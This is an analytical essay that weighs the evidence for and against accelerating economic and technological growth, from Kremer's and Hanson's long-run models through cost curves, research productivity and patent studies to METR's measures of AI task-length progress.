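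A close fit to past data does not guarantee a reliable forecast. The formula that von Foerster and his colleagues published described two thousand years of data to within about 7%, but it stopped working a decade or so later. They had also claimed that their date was stable, whereas dates from milestone lists tend to change with the person who compiles the list. They said that Charlemagne could have predicted their date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, but they did not show the calculation.

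### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's group only sketched why a larger population should grow faster. The economist Kremer (1993) supplied a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. Inventing something takes the same effort however many people use it, so one person's improved plough design can serve a village or a continent. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use them all.

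His simplest model has three steps:

1. People produce food from land, which is fixed, with technology A. Output is A·p^α, where p is the population and α is less than 1, so each extra worker adds less than the one before.
2. Population rises whenever income per person is above subsistence and falls whenever it is below. Better technology therefore leads to more people and not to richer ones. If land accounts for a third of output, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people.
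3. Technology grows at the rate g·p, where g is the inventiveness of one person.

Putting these together, population grows at the rate

g·p/(1 − α)

which is proportional to the population itself. This is von Foerster's curve, now derived from assumptions about inventors and farmers.

Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years. He found that annual population growth rose by about half a percentage point for each additional billion people, and was close to zero when population was close to zero, as the model requires. Average annual growth also rose over long periods, from less than 0.001% before 10,000 BC to 0.037% between then and the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600.

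Kremer's more original test used a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the land bridges between several parts of the world. The inhabitants began with similar technology, and he assumed that larger regions began with more people. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by 1500, when Europeans restored contact.

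| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | used to set the model |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | not calculated |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by area. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia. Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates that five regions would fall in this order by chance once in 120 times. This is good evidence that scale matters, but five cases cannot exclude other explanations, such as larger regions having more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The model's density for the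 Americas is also too low by a factor of six.

Kremer also explains the slowdown. Population takes time to adjust, so as technology speeds up, income gradually rises above subsistence. Beyond some level of income, people have fewer children as they get richer. From then on, more people still produce more ideas and more ideas still raise output, but the additional output makes people richer instead of more numerous.

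The growth of technology after that depends on whether existing knowledge makes new ideas easier or harder to find. Kremer considers a version of the model, due to the economist Charles Jones, in which the percentage gain from each inventor's work shrinks as technology advances. In that version, technology settles at a growth rate proportional to that of the population. If the population stops growing, technology eventually stops growing too, unless additional research comes from something other than a larger population.

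### Growth eras instead of a smooth curve

The economist Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, argued from the same history that the world economy has passed through a few eras, each with a roughly constant growth rate. Between eras, growth jumped to a much faster rate instead of speeding up continuously.

The growth rate can jump without any new cause at the time. When a small part of the economy grows much faster than the rest, it stays too small to affect the total for a long time. Once it overtakes the older part, the whole economy grows at its rate. Farming populations, for example, grew for several thousand years before they outnumbered hunters.

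Hanson fitted two models to estimates of world output over two million years. The first adds four exponential curves together. The second, which he prefers, uses three curves and lets each transition be sudden or gradual.

| Era | Doubling time, four curves | Doubling time, three curves |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from about 1730 | 58 years | none |
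| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The four-curve version had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. This better fit is weaker evidence for Hanson's model than it appears, because the four curves have eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has three. Hanson also has no explanation for the 58-year era, which seems to appear only because the Industrial Revolution was more gradual than a simple jump.

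If another jump were as large as the earlier ones, Hanson's preferred version would give an economy that doubles every one to three weeks. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, he gives the doubling time in days and calls the evidence weak. The timing is harder to estimate. His dates for the jump included 1976, 1996, 2032, 2067 and 2120, depending on which past era he used as a guide and what he assumed the eras had in common. Because he was extrapolating from two or three transitions, the forecast is closer to an analogy than a trend.

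The preferred version also put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2020, when the old and new parts of the economy would be equal in size. Growth would then be about 5.5% a year, the average of the two parts' rates, and still rising towards 11%. The world economy has actually grown 3% to 4% a year since 2000. The four-curve version was closer but still too fast, with a doubling time of 15 years compared with an actual 19 years between 2000 and 2019.

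### Adding chance to the curve

Both readings treat history as a smooth line with errors around it. A plague or an invention affects everything that comes after it, so the errors accumulate. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built a model that includes such shocks. He borrowed the mathematics from finance, where analysts use it for share prices. In rough form, the growth rate of world output y is

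s·y^B + δ + a random shock

where s and δ are constants, and B measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. When the economy doubles, the first term becomes about 1.46 times as large. A B of zero would mean no acceleration in the strict sense, and the estimate is 11 standard errors above that.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a less technical account of the work, describes running the model thousands of times from 10,000 BC to generate alternative histories. In one, the economy explodes before 3000 BC, and in others it still hasn't by AD 5000. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these histories, so the model appears to fit very well.

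In Roodman's model, infinite output is almost certain even with random shocks, which he had hoped would make it only a possibility. With 2019 output as the starting point, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that it never happens is about 1 in 10^69.

His own checks are the best reason to doubt the date. For each point in the data, he fitted the model only to earlier years and calculated the percentile at which the next figure fell in the range of predictions. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly from 0 to 100. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also very high. The last four, from 1990 on, were all low. Growth in the nineteenth century therefore broke with the earlier pattern, as Hanson would expect, and recent growth has been slower and steadier than the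 model predicts.

On a pure hyperbola with Roodman's B that reaches infinity in 2047, growth would have been about 6.5% in 2019 and would be nearly 9% now. Actual growth is less than half of that and is not rising. Other forecasts have had the same trouble. Hanson's best hyperbola reached infinity in 2004, and Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* put the date around 2040. When growth falls short of a hyperbola, the next fit gives a later date.

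Roodman still argues that the model deserves attention. In standard growth theory, steady growth almost never occurs if the economy produces all its inputs, including technology. Economists get steady growth only by assuming that something, such as population or technology, grows at a fixed rate. The steady growth of US output per person, about 1.7% a year since 1820, is therefore hard to explain, and the last two centuries could be a temporary departure from the longer trend. Roodman takes the model's infinity as a sign that the system is unstable and could either explode or collapse, and he considers AI the most likely cause of an explosion.

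This argument is strong as theory, but Kremer's work weakens its use as a forecast. Roodman's main model has a single variable, output, and treats all output as equally able to produce more growth. In 1700, extra output supported a larger population, and some of the additional people had ideas. Today most extra output raises incomes instead. The model omits population, so it cannot represent that change. The old feedback loop would return only if something turned output into additional inventors again.

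### How much the ancient figures can settle

The researcher Ben Garfinkel, who commented on drafts of Roodman's paper, objects that the figures for the ancient world are too weak to show whether growth followed a smooth curve or rose in a few jumps. This objection applies to everyone in the debate, because they use mostly the same data.

Most of the series go back to one book, an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote, as Roodman quotes them, that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Kremer used the book for 10,000 BC to 1900. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that the economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on it for all his estimates before 1500. Brad De Long combined Kremer's populations with a rule for guessing income per person, and Hanson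 used De Long's results. De Long noted that one set of estimates was close to those of other authorities, but warned that this "does not mean that the estimates are correct".

There is even less independent evidence for output before 1800. Roodman's series begins at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, which is four million people multiplied by $400, an estimate of subsistence income per person. Series like this therefore mostly track population.

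Kremer's appendix includes rival estimates, and they show how much depends on a single number. One comes from the ecologist Edward Deevey.

| | McEvedy and Jones | Deevey |
|---|---|---|
| Population in 4000 BC | 7 million | 86.5 million |
| Population in AD 1 | 170 million | 133 million |
| Population in 1650 | 545 million | 545 million |
| Yearly growth, 4000 BC to AD 1 | 0.080% | 0.011% |
| Yearly growth, AD 1 to 1650 | 0.071% | 0.085% |

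The two population figures for 4000 BC differ by a factor of twelve. With McEvedy and Jones's figure, growth did not speed up for more than five thousand years, although the population became 78 times larger. Under Kremer's simple equation, the growth rate should also have risen 78-fold. The steady growth matches Hanson's farming era, whose doubling time of 909 years corresponds to 0.076% a year. With Deevey's figure, growth became eight times faster. However, his series also has a burst of growth before 4000 BC, at about 0.07% a year, which doesn't fit well with either Kremer's equation or Hanson's steady growth.

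Kremer responds to much of this. He finds the relationship between population and growth in all three rival data sets he tried. Errors in very old figures make little difference to his main result, because growth was certainly tiny at the time. He attributes the periods of weak growth to disasters such as the Black Death, the Mongol conquests and the fall of the Ming dynasty. These replies support the claim that growth was far faster in 1960 than in 10,000 BC, which nobody seriously disputes, but they do much less to show that it rose smoothly in between.

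Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* explains that the short, fast modern phase could have resulted from continuous acceleration or from a new growth mode. The difference matters for forecasts. If acceleration is continuous, the slow growth of recent decades is a puzzle or an interruption. If growth comes in distinct eras, slow and steady growth is normal until the next jump, and the past offers very little help in predicting when, or whether, that jump will come.

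### Growth since the peak, and Nordhaus's tests

Records for the past half-century, which are much better than those for antiquity, show no acceleration in the strict sense for population or output. Population growth had fallen to half its peak rate by 2020, according to Roodman, and is now a little below 1% a year. The United Nations expects the population to peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall slightly by 2100, as Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026) reports. That implies average growth of less than 0.4% a year until the peak.

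World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing 3.7% a year. Since the rebound from the pandemic, it has grown a little over 3% a year. Subtracting population growth leaves a little over 2% a year per person. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes growth as roughly constant since 1900, after rising greatly over the longer run. Roodman set out to challenge the standard expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% or less this century as population growth fades and poorer countries finish catching up.

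The growth rate of one unusual measure kept rising for longer. In *Long-run evolution of the global economy*, the atmospheric scientist Garrett (2015) defines the world's wealth as the sum of all its past output, adjusted for inflation. This total grew by 0.71% a year in 1950, 1.93% in 1990 and a record 2.24% in 2008. But a running total responds slowly, so its growth rate would keep climbing toward 3.5% even if output grew at a constant 3.5% a year. Garrett found that the total's growth rate was itself rising by about 4% a year in 1950, and that this increase had since slowed to almost nothing.

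Long-run curves give no reason to expect a change of pace in any particular decade. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (working paper 2015, journal version 2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a "singularity", by which he meant a sharp and lasting rise in economic growth caused by cheap computing.

In his analysis, the outcome depends on whether information can replace other things. If it can, the economy will use more and more of the input that is getting cheaper fastest, and overall growth will approach the growth rate of computing. If it cannot, the slow parts of the economy, such as housing or nursing, will take a growing share of spending and hold the total back. This gave him tests on both sides of the market:

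- **Spending.** If information replaces other goods, households should spend a growing share of their budgets on the products whose prices fall fastest. Nordhaus found that spending had tended to move the other way, towards goods and services that were getting relatively more expensive.
- **Production.** If computers replace workers, capital should take a growing share of income, information equipment should make up a growing share of capital, and productivity and wages should grow faster and faster. The two shares had risen, but slowly. Productivity and wage growth had not accelerated.

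He concluded that the singularity was not near. His approach is more useful to a forecaster than another fitted curve, because the shares should change before growth does. However, his data predate the current generation of AI systems, so his result is weak evidence about their effects. His result also assumes that past substitution is a good guide, and a machine that could do most of a nurse's work would change the answer more than cheaper spreadsheets could.

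### Morris's index and the "different kind of animal"

The historian and archaeologist Ian Morris designed a broader measure than output for his book *Why the West Rules – For Now*. His index of social development scores how well a society can master its physical and intellectual environment and get things done. It combines four traits: energy use per person, the size of the largest city, the capacity to make war, and information technology. Each trait can earn up to 250 points in the year 2000, for a maximum total of 1,000. Morris scored the West and the East separately over roughly the past 15,000 years.

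The West scored about 906 points on Morris's index in 2000. Morris projected the growth of the twentieth century forward and arrived at about 5,000 points by 2103, when the East would catch up. That gain would be more than four times as large as the gain since the last ice age, but it requires growth of only about 1.7% a year. The projection assumes that the twentieth century's percentage growth rate will continue, so it involves no further acceleration in the strict sense. It also depends on giving equal weight to four very different traits, which is a reasonable choice but doesn't follow from the data.

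In the Stanford News interview *Humanity is turning into a 'different kind of animal,' Stanford historian says*, Morris pointed out that social development has collapsed several times. Rome and Song-dynasty China seem to have gone about as far as an agricultural economy could go, and both then stagnated and fell apart. He thinks the fossil-fuel economy may be approaching a similar limit, and describes this century as a race between innovation and a new dark age.

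The phrase "a different kind of animal" comes from the same interview, and the headline makes it sound more dramatic than Morris's answer. He was talking about ordinary biological evolution. Over the last 10,000 years, large and complex societies have changed which genes help people survive and have children, and this is changing the species "very, very slowly." He then described a separate process, in which people join technology to their bodies. He said the next hundred years "might" bring technologically enhanced "post-humans" as far removed from us as we are from Neanderthals.

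Morris's index scores cities, armies and energy use, all of which can grow fivefold while human bodies stay the same. It therefore supports neither his claim that humans are changing slowly through biology nor his claim that they are changing quickly through technology. The first claim would need evidence from genes, and the second would need evidence about implants, drugs or gene editing. Morris may be right about both, but his forecast of 5,000 points is about societies.

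## The measured pace of invention and research

World output is only an indirect measure of technology, because it also depends on how many people work, how much they invest and how well markets function. Economists and historians of science have more direct measures, such as the cost of particular products, progress per researcher, and counts of patents and scientific papers. If technology as a whole is speeding up, at least some of these should have a rising growth rate.

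### Cost curves for single technologies

The most famous series is Moore's law, the observation by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil relied on it heavily. But a fixed doubling time means steady growth, in this case 41% a year, so the series shows no acceleration in the strict sense.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, looked at whether other technologies follow the same pattern. They gathered yearly costs or prices for 66 products, from transistors to beer, and fitted a general form of Moore's law:

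p(t) = p0·exp(r·t)

In this formula, p is the cost, p0 is the starting cost and r is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when costs fall. Costs fell by a statistically significant amount for 53 of the 66 technologies. The table gives halving times for some of these, calculated from r.

| Technology | Yearly change in cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% | 10 months |
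| Hard disks | −44% | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | −39% | 1.4 years |
| Solar modules | −10% | 7 years |
| Cars (US) | −8% | 9 years |
| Milk (US) | −2% | 35 years |
| Crude oil | +1% | no fall |
| Nuclear electricity (US) | +14% | no fall |

Computer hardware and DNA sequencing improved at least three times as fast as every chemical, fuel, food and appliance on the list. Adjusted for inflation, coal cost about the same when Farmer and Lafond wrote as it had in 1890. Solar modules became 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013, but most of the drop came early. Farmer and Lafond estimate that prices had fallen about 10% a year since 1980, which implies roughly 16% a year before then.

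Computing is the main exception to constant rates. Farmer and Lafond cite two long-run studies, by Nordhaus and by Nagy and colleagues, that found computers improving faster than exponentially. The shrinking doubling times in Kurzweil's computing data are consistent with this finding. Farmer and Lafond suggest that a constant rate may be a good approximation only for periods of 50 years or less.

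Changes of pace are hard to detect in one series, partly because of how costs fluctuate. The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithms of the costs and treats each deviation as temporary. Farmer and Lafond used a random walk, in which each year's cost is the previous year's cost changed by r and by a permanent random shock. If a shortage doubles the price of solar modules, the straight-line method predicts a return to the old trend, while the random walk predicts that later falls will start from the higher price.

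To test their method, they pretended to stand at a past date, fitted the five latest yearly changes, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. They repeated this 6,391 times. In units of a technology's usual yearly volatility, the average squared error should be

(n − 1)/(n − 3) · (T + T²/n)

where n is the number of yearly changes used and T is the number of years ahead. The T inside the bracket comes from shocks piling up, and T²/n comes from misjudging the underlying rate. For transistors, a ten-year forecast from five changes gives a 150-fold fall in cost, with a typical error of about sixfold in either direction. That is still a useful forecast. But even with 38 years of transistor data, the rate would have to change by about a third between the first half and the second before anyone could be confident that it had changed at all. Some of the apparent steadiness of cost curves therefore reflects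 short, noisy records.

A rival rule, Wright's law, comes from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing and holds that each doubling of the total number of units ever made cuts the cost by the same percentage. If the cut is 20%, costs fall about 7% a year when total production doubles every three years, and almost 14% a year when it doubles every eighteen months. A surge in demand would therefore speed up progress under Wright's law, whereas progress under Moore's law depends only on time. The two are hard to separate because they give the same curve whenever production grows exponentially. Farmer and Lafond report that Nagy's group found them roughly tied as forecasting tools, and a later test in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) gave Wright's law only a slight advantage.

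Cost curves miss changes in quality, such as the improvement of television sets, and new products that have no earlier price. Even if each product improves at a constant rate, overall progress could accelerate if the fastest-improving products made up a growing share of the economy, but Nordhaus found household spending shifting away from them.

### The equation for producing ideas

Economists usually describe the pace of technology with an equation for how research turns into new knowledge:

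dA/dt = d·S^l·A^f

A is the level of technology, S is research effort and d is a constant. The exponent l measures the returns to effort. If l is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of new ideas, for instance because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent f measures how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. Knowledge helps if f is positive, because researchers can build on earlier results, and hinders if f is negative, because the easy discoveries have already been made. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) explains that economists first applied the equation to the productivity of whole economies and later to single fields such as computing hardware, farming and medicine.

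Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

d·S^l·A^(f−1)

If f = 1, as the economist Paul Romer assumed in 1990, the growth rate does not depend on A, so a fixed number of researchers produces steady exponential growth and a rising number produces acceleration in the strict sense. If f is above 1, technology grows hyperbolically even if the number of researchers never changes.

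With f below 1, growth from a fixed number of researchers gradually fades. To keep technology growing at a steady rate g, the number of researchers must also grow, at a rate s that exactly offsets the increasing difficulty:

l·s = (1 − f)·g, so g = l·s/(1 − f)

For example, if l = 1, f = −2 and the number of researchers grows by 4.5% a year, technology grows by 1.5% a year. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) develops this version, which Kremer had also considered.

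Technology can also increase the number of researchers. If S rises in proportion to A, the exponents l and f add up, and growth accelerates whenever their sum is above 1. In Kremer's account of history, better farming supported more people and therefore more inventors. AI systems that did research could restore that feedback. An estimate of f below 1 therefore rules out runaway growth from a fixed research workforce, but not from one that grows with technology.

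### Falling research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of technology by the effective number of researchers. They estimated that number by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the wage of a skilled worker. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density. Maintaining that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

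Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* summarises the figures but disputes their interpretation. The last column here is calculated from those figures, taking l as 1.

| | Growth per year | Increase in research effort | Implied f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 35%, compounded continuously | 18-fold | about 0.8 |
| Yields of major US crops, 1969–2009 | 1.5% | 6-fold to 24-fold, depending on the crop | about −2 to −4 |

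Across the US economy, research effort has risen about twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed.

Each doubling of chip density made the next one only about 14% harder, but over more than 20 doublings the difficulty grew 18-fold. Each doubling of crop yields made the next one at least eight times as hard. Because f is below 1 in both fields, neither would have kept growing at a steady rate with a fixed number of researchers.

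One objection is that Bloom and colleagues count equal percentage gains as equal amounts of progress. A 35% gain added far more transistors to a chip in 2014 than in 1971, so the number added per researcher rose more than 100,000-fold over that period. Percentages are a reasonable choice if each doubling of computing power is worth about the same to users, but that is an assumption about value that the data can't settle.

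Nordmann (2008) also points out in *Singular Simplicity* that chip manufacturers adopted Moore's law as a plan and spent heavily to meet it. Steady growth therefore partly reflects their decision to keep raising R&D budgets, and nobody observed how fast chips would have improved on a flat budget.

There are good reasons to expect research to get harder. The economist Benjamin Jones found that as a field accumulates knowledge, inventors are older when they produce their first invention and work in larger teams. The AI researcher Chollet (2012) made the same argument in *The Singularity is not coming*, using a small simulation. He gave 100 potential discoveries random values for their impact and the effort they required. Researchers with limited effort arrived one after another, and each chose the most valuable set of discoveries still available. The first produced an average impact of 801,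 the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that exponentially growing resources produce only linear progress.

His result follows almost entirely from assuming a fixed pool of discoveries from which people take the best first. He recognised that a new field opens up a new pool, but argued, without offering data, that new fields also become harder to found. In the cases Bloom and colleagues studied, rising effort sustained exponential growth, not the linear growth of his model.

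### Patents per research dollar

Bloom and colleagues inferred the flow of ideas from growth, so anything else that holds growth back looks like a shortage of ideas. In an example from Asterisk, researchers develop better seeds but farmers don't buy them, so crop yields stagnate even though the research succeeded.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) counted ideas separately from growth by linking US patents to census records for all private firms with employees. R&D spending tripled after 1977 while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, the same pattern Bloom found. But patents per dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017. In the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its R&D spending could expect about 20% more patents, and by 2016 about 40% more. According to Asterisk, firms also produced three times as many "breakthrough" patents per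 dollar, meaning patents whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.

Older studies found the opposite partly because the firms they covered were unrepresentative. Patents per dollar did fall among publicly traded companies. But manufacturers' share of patents dropped from more than half in the 1970s to less than a third by the 2010s, as patenting moved towards information and professional services.

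Fort and colleagues also found that firms whose patent stocks grew faster tended to raise their sales per worker faster, and that this link did not weaken over time. The growth in sales per worker that patents did not account for did weaken. Asterisk argues that this is because markets no longer shift enough business from weaker firms to better ones. Fort and colleagues are more cautious, and suggest that firms may benefit less from each other's ideas than they used to.

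This is strong evidence against the claim that firms have become worse at producing patentable ideas, but weaker evidence about ideas in general. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas and that patent offices change their practices. US courts also made software much easier to patent in the 1990s, which would raise patents per dollar without any change in inventiveness. According to Asterisk, the average patent has lost stock-market value. Even if their interpretation is entirely right, economic growth didn't speed up, because the extra ideas did not raise productivity.

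### Patent counts and faster-than-exponential growth

Total patent counts appear to give more support to acceleration. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, plotted all US patents from 1835 to 2010, fitted the growth equation dx/dt = a·x^p, and found three periods. The power p was about 1 during the industrial revolution, meaning exponential growth, and then fell to about 0.5. From about 1980 it was between 1.5 and 2, meaning hyperbolic growth, and their fit for this period reaches infinity in 2027.

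That fit implies that the total grew about fivefold between the start of 2010 and the middle of 2024, but it grew by less than 60%. The US patent office had issued about 7.6 million numbered patents by 2010 and issued number 12 million in June 2024. Solé and colleagues had warned that choosing which years to fit was far from simple, and that economic and patent-office factors had caused some of the rapid changes. Their three periods also show no general rise in the power, and Bellina's group found that US patents had grown roughly exponentially since 1860. Chollet objects that patent counts measure how many people work in a field more than how fast it advances.

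Their theoretical results are more useful than the date. In their model, inventors combine k existing inventions to make a new one, and older inventions gradually drop out of use. If old inventions become less useful slowly, following a power law with exponent c, growth becomes hyperbolic when

k > 1/(1 − c)

With c = 0.5, combining two inventions at a time gives only exponential growth, while combining three gives a singularity. If old inventions fade faster, so that only recent ones matter, the total can look hyperbolic at first but always ends up growing by a constant number each year. The long-run pace of combination therefore depends on how long inventors keep finding uses for old ideas, but the early data look the same either way.

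### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

Another line of research looks at what later scientists do with each discovery. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that both papers and patents had become less disruptive since the mid-twentieth century. They used the CD index, which examines everything published in the five years after a paper that cites either the paper itself or the works in its reference list:

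CD = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. A score of 1 means that later researchers cited the paper without its references, and −1 means that they always cited it with them. If 5 later papers cite only the new paper, 2 cite both and 3 cite only the references, the score is 0.3.

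Holst and colleagues (2024) argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that missing data explain the decline in disruptiveness. A paper without references gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because it has no predecessors for later papers to cite. An ordinary paper gets the same score if the database has lost its reference list. Such gaps are more common in old records, so better record-keeping alone would make disruptiveness appear to fall. When Holst and colleagues removed the effect of papers with no recorded references, the decline disappeared for papers and became smaller for patents. They also checked 100 such papers in their database and found that 93 did have references.

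Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the critics' own data were the problem. About 20% of the works in those data that Park and colleagues could match to other databases were not research. They included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*. Such works fell from 40% of the sample in 1945 to 8% in 2010, which could explain why the share of works without references shrank. Of the 100 papers the critics checked, 48 were also in the database Park and colleagues had used, which had the references for 45 of them.

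They then excluded every paper without references from the critics' preferred data, and average disruptiveness still fell by about 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. The critics' statistical model, which has a separate term for papers without references, also showed a significant decline. For papers, the fall was nearly as large as the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize.

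Another exchange concerned a computer experiment that randomly shuffles all the citations while keeping each paper's number of references and citations the same. Holst and colleagues found that average disruptiveness declined in the shuffled data too, which suggests that the trend can arise without any real change. Park and colleagues answered that shuffling largely preserves c, so the shuffled data keep part of the original trend. When they dropped c from the formula, disruptiveness fell in the real data and stayed flat in the shuffled data.

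Park and colleagues have the stronger argument so far. They cite nearly 100 other studies that found a decline, some without using citations. But their check of the 48 papers is weaker than it looks. It shows that their database handled those papers correctly. The relevant test would be to take the papers that have no references in their database and count how many really have none.

The index is also an average, so it can fall while the number of disruptive works holds steady. Park, Leahey and Funk reported in 2023 that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents had stayed nearly constant while the total published grew enormously. A constant number from a much larger research workforce fits Bloom's finding that research productivity is falling, and is not evidence of either acceleration or collapse. The pattern varies by field, and several studies have found rising disruptiveness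 in young areas such as AI and fetal surgery.

### The stagnation thesis

The economists Robert Gordon and Tyler Cowen argue that technological progress, at least in rich countries, has slowed since about 1970. Gordon's main evidence is output per hour worked in the United States, which he found had grown by about 1.8% a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.8% from 1920 to 1970 and 1.6% from 1970 to 2014. US official statistics give a more detailed picture of the period after the war:

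| Period | Approximate yearly growth in US output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.8% |
| 1973–1995 | 1.5% |
| 1995–2005 | 3% |
| 2005–2019 | 1.5% |

Productivity growth has been around 2% since 2019. The jump after 1995, which economists link to computers and the Internet, lasted about a decade and only brought growth back to its post-war level.

Gordon's explanation is that many of the greatest improvements, such as replacing a city's wells with piped water or bringing electric light to a home, can happen only once. Travel went from the speed of a horse to the speed of a jet, but today's airliners fly no faster than those of 1960. Later inventions may be just as clever but change daily life less, because the most pressing needs have already been met. Cowen accepts much of this but expects the slowdown to end eventually, while Gordon expects slow growth to continue.

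Nordmann, a philosopher of technology, made the same case by comparing lifetimes. His grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% during her life. Nordmann was born in 1956 and mainly saw the development of information technology. He concluded that he had seen less progress than his parents, and far less than his grandparents.

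Like a list of milestones, the comparison depends on which inventions are chosen. One reader set out to support Nordmann by listing the changes since about 1957, but changed his mind as the list grew to include jet travel, pacemakers, satellite navigation, medical scanners and the web. Nordmann was also comparing his own first 52 years with the whole of his grandmother's life. The fall in child mortality is better evidence, because it measures an effect on people and doesn't depend on choosing inventions. It also supports Gordon's argument that some gains cannot be repeated, since a rate that has fallen by 80% can fall by at most another 20% of its original level.

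Output figures leave out the value of free services such as online search and maps, as many technologists point out. But they also left out most of the value of antibiotics, which cost little compared with the lives they saved. Mismeasurement explains the slowdown only if it has become much worse since 1970.

The evidence for a slowdown also depends on the starting date. Jones, like Roodman, stresses that US living standards have grown steadily, at about 2% a year, with some faster and slower decades. On that view, the middle of the twentieth century was unusually good and the decades since have been fairly normal. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a post on the Progress Forum, argues that slowing growth is a historical aberration, because over the long run people have become better at finding ideas faster than ideas have become harder to find. This fits the rise in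 growth between 1700 and 1970, but much of that rise came from population growth, which is now falling. The US growth rate has not risen since 1970 on any of these readings.

### How fast people adopt new technology

Writers who believe in acceleration often reply that new products now reach people much faster. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. This is good evidence that the time between invention and first use has shrunk.

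The evidence is less clear on whether products now spread faster once people can buy them. About a third of US households had a telephone in 1920, more than forty years after its invention, and it took until the 1940s to reach half. About a third of American adults had a smartphone in 2011, and about four fifths did by 2019. But television spread at least as fast, from about 9% of US households in 1950 to 87% in 1960, so the fastest adoption has hardly sped up in sixty years.

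Much of the difference in how fast products spread comes from the infrastructure they need. The telephone company had to run a wire to every house, while smartphones used radio networks that mobile operators had already built, and television needed only a few transmitters and an electricity supply that most homes already had. Faster adoption can therefore result from existing infrastructure, so it is a poor measure of how quickly people are inventing new things.

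Adoption figures also count the owners of a technology but don't measure how much they use it. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that poorer countries now receive new technologies much sooner than they once did, but the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively people use them has widened.

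## AI progress since 2019, and whether AI speeds up its own development

No general measure of invention shows a clear and lasting rise in its growth rate, but AI is the most promising place to look for one. AI systems have improved quickly on almost every test since 2019, and unlike better seeds or faster aeroplanes, they can do some of the research that leads to their successors.

### Task length as a yardstick

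METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Skilled people first do the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, so that METR knows how long each one takes. An AI model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that gives its chance of success at each length. The model's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. A horizon of one hour means that the model succeeds half the time on work that takes a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may finish in minutes.

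OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. GPT-5 reached 214 minutes in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The table's first three rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the last comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). The growth per year is calculated from the doubling times.

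| Data used | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 4.2 months | 7-fold |

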